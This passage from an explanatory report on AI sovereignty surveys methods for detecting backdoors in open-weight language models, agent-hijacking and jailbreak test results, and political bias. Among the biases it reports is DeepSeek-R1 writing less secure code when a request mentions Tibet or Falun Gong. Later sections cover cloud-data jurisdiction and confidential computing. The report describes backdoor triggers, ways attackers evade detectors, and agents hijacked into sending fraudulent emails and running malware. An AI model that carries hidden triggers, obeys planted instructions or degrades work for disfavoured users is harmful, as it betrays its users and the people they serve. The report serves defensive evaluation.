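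*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two advances since then. One is a more specialised form of training that was better at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. The other is a simple detector that uses internal activity to predict when the model is about to misbehave. Given one normal case and one case of imminent misbehaviour, the detector ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

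This detector responds only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before purchase. The Seoul company could run the detector each time the model handles a letter. It could not do this with a closed model, because it would have no access to the model's internal activity. But the researchers tested the detector on models they had backdoored themselves, and a more careful attacker might plant a backdoor that is harder to detect.

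### Finding a backdoor before using the model

A model is easiest to inspect when the defender has a trusted earlier version to compare it with. A hospital supplier would have one if it paid a contractor to adapt a model it already trusted. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a script that compares the two sets of weights and lists on one page the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads the page and a description of what the contractor was supposed to do.

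In Bulut's main test, the backdoor made models send web requests to the wrong address. The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. But it missed every backdoor that changed a single character of the address, and all 48 planted through adapters, which are small additions to a model's existing weights. A behavioural check that needs little computing caught 46 of the 47 by running both versions on six example tasks and comparing the words each was likely to produce. Reading weights may therefore be no better than this check.

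*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method of comparing weights, which detected every backdoor in the study. At first it also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. A correction removed those false alarms, but a buyer may not know how a supplier trained its model.

None of this helps much with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot made every earlier version too. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, need only the finished weights. Their scanner exploits the fact that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well:

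1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Some of the results contain pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring.
3. It scores each string by three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from the usual one.
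4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to their trigger and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent. An inexact trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but an attacker could use a topic or a writing style instead.

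*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can find some hidden behaviours, which a model shows only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour because it never sees the trigger during this training. One suspect model in their tests quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The two models differed noticeably even on prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, which would give an investigator a clue to the trigger.

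The method produced a strong signal for all eight backdoored models. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the detector, its backdoor worked less than half the time. However, they had deliberately placed some test prompts close to the triggers, and a meaningless password has no related topics that would reveal it. A person must also review the results, because about 26 of the 518 prompt groups will always be in the top 5 per cent, even if the model has no backdoor.

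Some researchers think a defender has to know what kind of harm to look for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that models contain many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Searching for any hidden rule would therefore produce many false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues show that a general search can still find suspicious areas, but somebody has to decide which ones are malicious.

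Even testers who know what harmful behaviour to look for may not find the word that triggers it. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried some 24,000 possible trigger words on a selection of them. The real trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 tests, even though the researchers had made sure it was on the list. In one Qwen model it ranked 345th, because so many other words also made the model drop its refusals. The researchers also trained models to speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. That backdoor has no secret trigger word, and only someone who already suspected it would think to check for it.

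A customer without access to the weights has even less information for finding a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, but none in one of the six models.

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
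|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | A trusted earlier version and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47; none of 48 in adapters | 7 of 320 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights, and usually a fixed trigger | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model and someone to review the results | Signal in 8 of 8 | About 26 of 518 prompt groups need review |
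| Hughes and colleagues | The weights and the feared behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Many harmless words also change behaviour |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Only the ability to run the model | Trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |

These results come from different models and backdoors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. An attacker can also adjust the training to avoid detection. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensely than usual. The largest model in any of these studies had 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

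When backdoors are rare, an alarm from even a good detector is weak evidence. If one of 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, a detector as accurate as Bulut's would probably catch it but would also flag about 22 of the clean models. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and a clean scan reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whether a state has done it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a state planting a backdoor in a widely used open model. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) calls DeepSeek a profound threat to American security, but its main accusations are that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China and that the model covertly censors information as Chinese law requires. Running the downloaded weights at home avoids the data transfer but not the censorship.

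The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since current methods could easily miss a backdoor that an intelligence agency had designed with care. But a state that planted one would take a considerable risk. It could not recall the file once millions of people had copies, and researchers could examine those copies for years with better tools. A single confirmed backdoor could drive foreign customers away from every Chinese developer.

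To use a backdoor, the state would also have to get the trigger into the target model's input. If it can slip a secret phrase into a hospital's referral letters, it can probably slip in an ordinary hostile instruction, which needs no preparation during training and is easier to deny. A backdoor is more useful when the trigger occurs naturally, such as a date or the name of a ministry. For most companies, a model that follows instructions from the wrong person is a more immediate danger than a backdoor.

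### Models that obey the wrong person

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and put malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

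Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's next major result on agent security, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), fitted that claim less well. Hugging Face had used this model to investigate its break-in. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a careful customer would. It chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each of several situations, and none of the chosen attacks ever worked on GLM-5.2.

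CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' additional filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. Someone who downloads a model can also add filters, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that, according to The Next Web, checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

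GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. These weaknesses matter more to the public than to the Seoul company, whose staff would be the model's only users. Hijacking is a greater concern for the company, because referral letters come from outside.

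GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that the weakness was specific to DeepSeek rather than common to Chinese models. Zhipu works under the same laws as DeepSeek and built a much more resistant model about a year after the DeepSeek model that CAISI had tested. American developers also differ from one another. The Next Web reports that the safety group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

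A large public contest supports the same view. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Success rates varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on less secure ones too, but rarely the other way round.

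National rules can still influence what developers work on. A Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to control what its model says about Taiwan, but may have less reason to stop it from following instructions in a forged referral letter. Customers could give developers that reason by testing models for hijacking and refusing to buy those that fail.

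The Seoul company can also protect itself, whichever model it uses, by tightly restricting what the model can do. A program that can only draft a letter for a doctor to sign can do much less harm than an agent that can search every patient's record and send email.

### Slanted answers

Chinese models differ most clearly from American ones on political subjects. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 5 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese agreed with such narratives, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

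The language of the question can matter more than the choice of model. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI did not test Korean, so a Korean buyer would have to run that test itself.

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for signs of censorship in two older Chinese models, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. They found a modest signal in both, but it was much weaker than in any of the backdoored models. The method can show that training changed how a model handles a subject, but not that anyone intended the change.

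None of this is likely to matter for discharge letters, but it would matter a great deal to a ministry that used the model to summarise foreign news. A small slant repeated across thousands of summaries is hard to notice in any one of them.

### Tibet and insecure code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full DeepSeek-R1 model, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, who the code was for. It used 121 descriptions and repeated every request five times, for 30,250 responses in all. Another AI model graded the code. CrowdStrike compared this grader with a human expert on 85 samples and found that it identified vulnerable code correctly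 91 per cent of the time.

When a request did not describe the customer, 19 per cent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote it.

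The refusals are stronger evidence than the security flaws. Each description produced only 250 programs, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 normally. About six of the 121 descriptions would pass a standard significance test by chance. But chance would not explain why the worst results clustered on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to sabotage these customers. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the party's line taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. Similarly, researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Unusual details in a prompt might also simply distract the model. Researchers could test these explanations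 by training two copies of one model, only one of them on political material, and giving both the same programming tasks.

The cause matters less to a customer in Tibet, who gets worse code either way. But the finding shows that a model can behave as if it had a backdoor even when nobody planted one. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's answers, and its bias was often more extreme than R1's. A company that distills a Chinese model into an American one may therefore pass on the Chinese model's political bias.

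### The same tests for American and European models

American models are no harder to backdoor than Chinese ones. Hughes and colleagues used five American models and one Chinese model. One attack, which made models speak badly of Elon Musk, worked at least as often on four of the five American models as on the Chinese one. It worked every time on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in an OpenAI model using only the training service that OpenAI sold to customers.

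American models did better than DeepSeek's in CAISI's security tests, but when CAISI tested for slant, it looked only for Chinese narratives. A low score on that test is not evidence that a model treats American positions fairly. A Korean ministry could test for slant itself by writing questions about disputes with Washington, Beijing and Tokyo and putting them to every model in Korean.

Much less is known about European models. CAISI's evaluation compared DeepSeek's models only with American ones, and ToxScreen included no European model. Outsiders can search the training data of Switzerland's Apertus for poisoned documents, but 250 of them would be hard to find in so much text without knowing the trigger. Buyers considering Mistral have to rely largely on their own tests and their opinion of the company and the French government.

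The Seoul company could reduce its reliance on any one country by running two models from different countries, such as Amazon's Ergo and a Kimi model, on the same notes. Ordinary software would compare the medicines and warnings in the two drafts and send every disagreement to a pharmacist. A backdoor in one model would show up as a disagreement, even if nobody knew the trigger. The check would fail only where both models made the same mistake, which could happen if they had learned from the same poisoned web pages or the same teacher model.

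## Whether law and technology can make foreign computing safe

Running two large models takes expensive hardware, so the Seoul company might rent machines from an American cloud company instead of buying its own. Or it might decide that only a closed American model checks drug combinations well enough. Either way, a foreign company would control the machine that reads the patients' notes. Laws and contracts can forbid that company to look at the notes, while encryption and special hardware can prevent it from reading them, even under a court order. An AI developer that puts its model weights in another company's data center has a similar worry about the data center's owner.

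### Why a data centre's location does not settle whose law applies

Cloud companies often answer fears about foreign governments by offering to store data in the customer's own country. Local law then applies to the data, but foreign law may apply as well. For example, American authorities can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data that American companies store abroad. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, notes that the authorities need a judge's warrant and reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), however, lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant, including data on servers abroad.

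An intelligence agency might want the discharge letter of a general or a minister, even though it has little reason to want ten thousand ordinary ones. If it obtained that letter, the Seoul company would probably never find out.

Other democracies also make legal claims to data stored abroad. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld a police order requiring the French cloud company OVH to hand over customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. Two months later, Chatham House reports, the Canadian government warned in a white paper that foreign legal claims over data stored in Canada threatened the country's data sovereignty. A 2023 EU regulation also lets the authorities of one member state demand electronic evidence directly from a cloud company, wherever the company stores it.

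The Seoul company will therefore learn more by asking which companies can access the readable notes and which governments can give those companies orders.

### What the cloud companies said under oath

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. heise online's *Not sovereign* says the senators asked about data from the central purchasing body for schools and town halls. They asked him to guarantee that this data would never reach American authorities without France's explicit agreement, and he replied that he could not, according to PPC Land. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

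A committee of France's lower house questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the same subject in May 2026. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft said that it had never given foreign authorities the data of a French public-sector customer, and that it knew of one such case among private companies in three years. Amazon said that it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. The committee pressed all three on whether they would obey an American judge once their appeals had failed, and only Google plainly said that it follows court rulings.

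Disclosures under ordinary warrants therefore seem to be rare. The testimony is weaker evidence about intelligence requests, because American law restricts what companies may say about them. Google publishes the number of these requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, which could mean none or several hundred.

Orders to stop serving a customer come from other laws, mainly sanctions and the export rules behind the June 2026 shutdown. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and the head of Microsoft France repeated this under oath in 2026. The report and the denial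 can both be true, because the court could keep its service while one official lost his email. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, but this does not establish who made the decision.

Google's representative was more direct at the 2026 hearing, confirming that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court who is also under American sanctions, could not open a Gmail account even for private use. Storing Guillou's email in Paris would not help, because the sanctions bind Google wherever it keeps its servers.

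### Four kinds of sovereign cloud

Cloud companies have responded to these fears with services that they call sovereign. The word covers very different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What it prevents | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data storage | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Routine transfers of data out of the region | Almost everything, since the foreign company owns and runs the service |
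| Local staff | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Access by employees abroad; failure if links to other regions break | The owner's consent, new software and chips |
| Locally owned operator | S3NS, which uses Google's technology; Bleu, which uses Microsoft's | Access by the American company's staff; most direct orders from Washington | Licences, updates and security fixes |
| Disconnected installation | Google Distributed Cloud; Microsoft's Azure Local | Remote reading and remote shutdown | Licences, updates that someone carries in, spare parts and new models |

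Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. The company says that staff in Europe run the service, have all the source code and could keep it running if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world. It also promises 12 months' notice before it ends any part of the service, twice as long as DoorDash thought it would need to replace its most deeply embedded Chinese model. But Amazon owns the whole service through German subsidiaries. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), concludes that this gives customers narrower legal protection than a locally owned operator would. If the US government gave Amazon an order, the managers of the German subsidiaries would have to decide whether to refuse their owner.

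S3NS avoids that problem because the French defence company Thales controls it. Google owns 5 per cent and has no vote. Google leaves software updates on a quarantine server, and Thales alone decides whether and when to install them. Washington could still pressure Thales, which has a large business in the United States, but it could not simply order Google to hand over the data.

This independence takes time and money. S3NS needed five years to earn SecNumCloud, a French security qualification meant to put data beyond the reach of foreign laws. It succeeded in December 2025, but in May 2026 it still lacked most of Google's AI services, which were due by the end of the year. According to Richard, French government auditors found that qualified services cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's ordinary ones. Partly because of this cost, a Senate committee narrowed a bill that would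 have required this kind of protection for all public data. Its version covers only sensitive data, exempts small towns and starts in 2030.

Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if the updates stop, but it might not be safe for that long. Microsoft's technology director in France, Philippe Limantour, told the committee that a cloud could go without updates for several six-month periods before the risks became serious. The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, cited a much shorter estimate from France's cybersecurity agency, that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit a flaw. The experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks supports the shorter estimate. The operator of a cut-off cloud would need to disconnect it from the internet or find its own engineers to repair the software.

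### Closed models in a locked room

A disconnected installation can include a closed model. In 2025, Google began selling its Gemini models for use on machines with no link to Google or the internet. Its representative told the French committee that nobody can cut off a system that is already disconnected. Microsoft also offers AI models for disconnected sites.

This would give the Seoul company much of the privacy and continuity of a downloaded model. But as with any licensed copy, the company would still depend on the vendor for its licence and updates, and someone would have to carry in every security fix and new model by hand.

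The vendor may hold back its newest model for fear that its weights will be stolen. Meinhardt and colleagues also question how isolated some of these installations are. They cite a finding that many European defence agencies may remain exposed to a remote shutdown because their systems depend heavily on American cloud companies.

### Repackaged dependence

Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main sovereignty offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that the offers increase a country's control over its data and machines, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another company's. OpenAI adapts its models to a country's languages and data, but does not let the country inspect or modify the underlying systems.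 Buying from smaller companies outside the United States reduces dependence only partly, since most of them build on foreign technology too.

Providers have answered this kind of criticism mostly by defending interdependence. Two months before the study appeared, Microsoft told the French committee that no state could master the whole AI supply chain alone. Google argued that the danger was going without the world's best technology. Nvidia describes its data centres as locally owned and operated, according to CIO Dive, and cites France's finance ministry, which uses AI agents on infrastructure controlled in France.

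Both sides have a point, because a buyer can remain dependent and still be much safer. A customer of ordinary hosted access may lose the service in an afternoon, while a customer of S3NS should have months to move, though this helps only if it uses them. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019 and promised the arrangement would last two years. In July 2025 a Senate inquiry, summarised in the Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, found that the platform was still there and that France had never carried out its plan to move it. Documents the inquiry obtained suggested that a French host could have met the security requirements but would have taken five to eight months longer to set up.

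### How confidential computing works

Cloud companies already encrypt data on their disks and networks, and many let the customer keep the key. But an ordinary server has to decrypt a patient's note before a model can read it, and at that moment the server's operator can read it too. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Suppose the Seoul company sends a note to a closed American model on a rented machine:

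1. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator's own software sees only scrambled data there.
2. The chip then proves what it is running. It calculates a fingerprint of the software in the isolated area and signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
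3. If the two match, the company releases the key to its notes, and the model's developer releases the key to the weights. If the software is a different version, they keep their keys and nothing runs.
4. The processor checks the accelerator in a similar way and sends it the notes and weights over an encrypted connection. The accelerator decrypts them internally and calculates with readable numbers, which the operator's software cannot reach.
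5. The finished letter leaves the machine encrypted, and only the company can open it.

This also strengthens the company's legal position. Microsoft told the French committee that it cannot hand over readable data, even under a court order, when the customer holds the keys in such a system. However, Limantour could not say what share of Microsoft's customers protect their data this way.

The fingerprint also helps against manipulation. If it covers the weights, the company will notice when the provider replaces the model it tested. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the software is the same, so somebody still has to inspect the software for ways it could leak the notes. Apple publishes the software behind its confidential AI service so that outsiders can inspect it. The company must also trust the chipmakers, which vouch for the signatures. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American,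 so a ministry that fears the US government would still have to trust an American company.

Confidential computing usually slows large models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4 to 8 per cent less text with it. The loss shrank when the chips handled longer texts or more requests at once. At that rate, an operator of the 64-chip installation for Kimi K3 would need three to six more chips to make up the loss.

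Encryption slows a model much more when the model doesn't fit in the accelerator's memory, because the machine has to encrypt everything it moves in and out. *PipeLLM*, a paper from 2024, reports that a model with 66 billion parameters lost 88 per cent of its speed in such a set-up. Encrypting data in advance, while the accelerator was busy, cut the loss to less than 20 per cent across the models tested. All these models were far smaller than Kimi K3, which needs many accelerators working together. The H100 offered little protection for the fast links between accelerators, but Nvidia added encryption for them in its next generation of chips.

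### When the host is the attacker

Confidential computing defends well against a hacker who breaks into the cloud company's network, or an employee who misuses a password. It defends much less well against someone who can open the server. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment attached to a server to defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's processors. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

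TEE.fail showed that an attacker could read protected data and forge the proof of what a machine was running. A customer who accepted the forged proof would send its keys to the attacker. Nvidia's system relies partly on the processor's proof, so the forgery also undermined the protection of its accelerators, although the attack did not break into the accelerators themselves.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop attacks of this kind by people with physical access, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security around the machines could reduce the risk. The Battering RAM team thinks a full fix would require redesigned memory encryption, and therefore new chips. Several companies that sell confidential computing have since started a register, Proof of Cloud, which links individual machines to known data centres. This could expose a criminal who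 runs a doctored server in a garage, but it offers little protection if the attacker owns a known data centre.

How much this matters depends on whom the customer fears. A large cloud company that opened its servers to spy on a hospital supplier in Seoul would risk its whole business, and it would have to involve technicians who might talk. The supplier could reasonably accept the risk of being spied on. OpenAI has more to worry about in Abu Dhabi, where the host government could get its own people into the building. RAND puts a standard operation by a leading state agency at about $10 million, ten thousand times the price of the TEE.fail equipment.

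A developer can respond by employing its own guards and technicians, sealing the servers and fitting sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens a case. These measures make theft harder, but the security of the weights then depends again on people and locks in a foreign country. Confidential computing is therefore a useful extra layer of protection, but a poor reason to send abroad a model that the developer would otherwise keep at home.

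### Computing on encrypted data

A customer wouldn't have to trust the server if the server never had to decrypt the notes. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the company wants a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. It adds a secret 700 to the 3 and a secret 200 to the 4, and sends the stranger 703 and 204. The stranger returns the sum, 907. The company subtracts 900, the sum of its two secret numbers, and gets 7.

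Real systems can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, and those two operations make up most of the work in a language model. The model's other steps have to be approximated with additions and multiplications. Each operation also adds a little random error to the encrypted numbers, so the computer must regularly refresh them before the errors grow large enough to ruin the answer. This refreshing takes a lot of time.

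*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, a paper from January 2026, gives an idea of the speed. The researchers ran Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, on eight Nvidia graphics cards. The model could read up to 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 were encrypted, and it took 33 seconds to produce each new token. A discharge letter of 500 tokens would take:

500 × 33 seconds = 16,500 seconds, or about 4.6 hours

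One of those cards can normally produce dozens of tokens a second with the same model, so the encrypted version is well over a thousand times slower. The 128 private tokens would hold fewer than a hundred words of English, too few for most doctors' notes. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as that model, although it does not use all of them for every token. Amazon told the French committee it had no widely available service of this kind, and Microsoft said its confidential computing does not use the technique.

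Even at a practical speed, homomorphic encryption would solve only part of the problem. The server in this experiment could read the weights, so the method would not protect OpenAI's models from the owner of the servers they run on. The customer also could not tell from the encryption alone whether the server had used the right model. A provider that cannot read its customers' requests would find it hard to check them for misuse, so it may be reluctant to offer its strongest models this way.

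The Seoul company has a simpler way to expose less patient data. It could write discharge letters, which require the full note, with a downloaded model on its own server. To check for dangerous drug combinations, it could send the American model only a list of medicines, the patient's age and a few test results, without a name or hospital number. A very rare combination of these details might still identify someone, and the check would stop if the supplier withdrew access. But an American agency that obtained the details would learn much less than from the letter.

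The table compares the main methods against loss of service, loss of secrets and hidden manipulation.

| Method | Loss of service | Loss of secrets | Hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a foreign provider | Adds notice or compensation, but a government order can override it | Provider can contest requests but may have to obey in the end | Can forbid unannounced changes, which customers struggle to detect |
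| Local data storage | No protection | Stops routine transfers, but not orders to the owner | No protection |
| Foreign-owned cloud with local staff | Survives broken links; the owner can still close it | Keeps out staff abroad; the owner may still receive orders | Local engineers can examine the code |
| Locally owned operator | Keeps running for a time without updates | Blocks most foreign orders; the operator itself may see the data | Operator can inspect updates first |
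| Disconnected closed model | Strong until the licence or hardware runs out | Strong for the customer's data; puts the vendor's weights at risk | Stops later changes, but not flaws from training |
| Confidential computing | No protection | Strong against remote intruders; weaker against a host that opens the server | Can reveal a changed model, but not flaws from training |
| Computing on encrypted data | No protection | Strong for the customer's data, but far too slow for large models; does not hide weights | No protection by itself |
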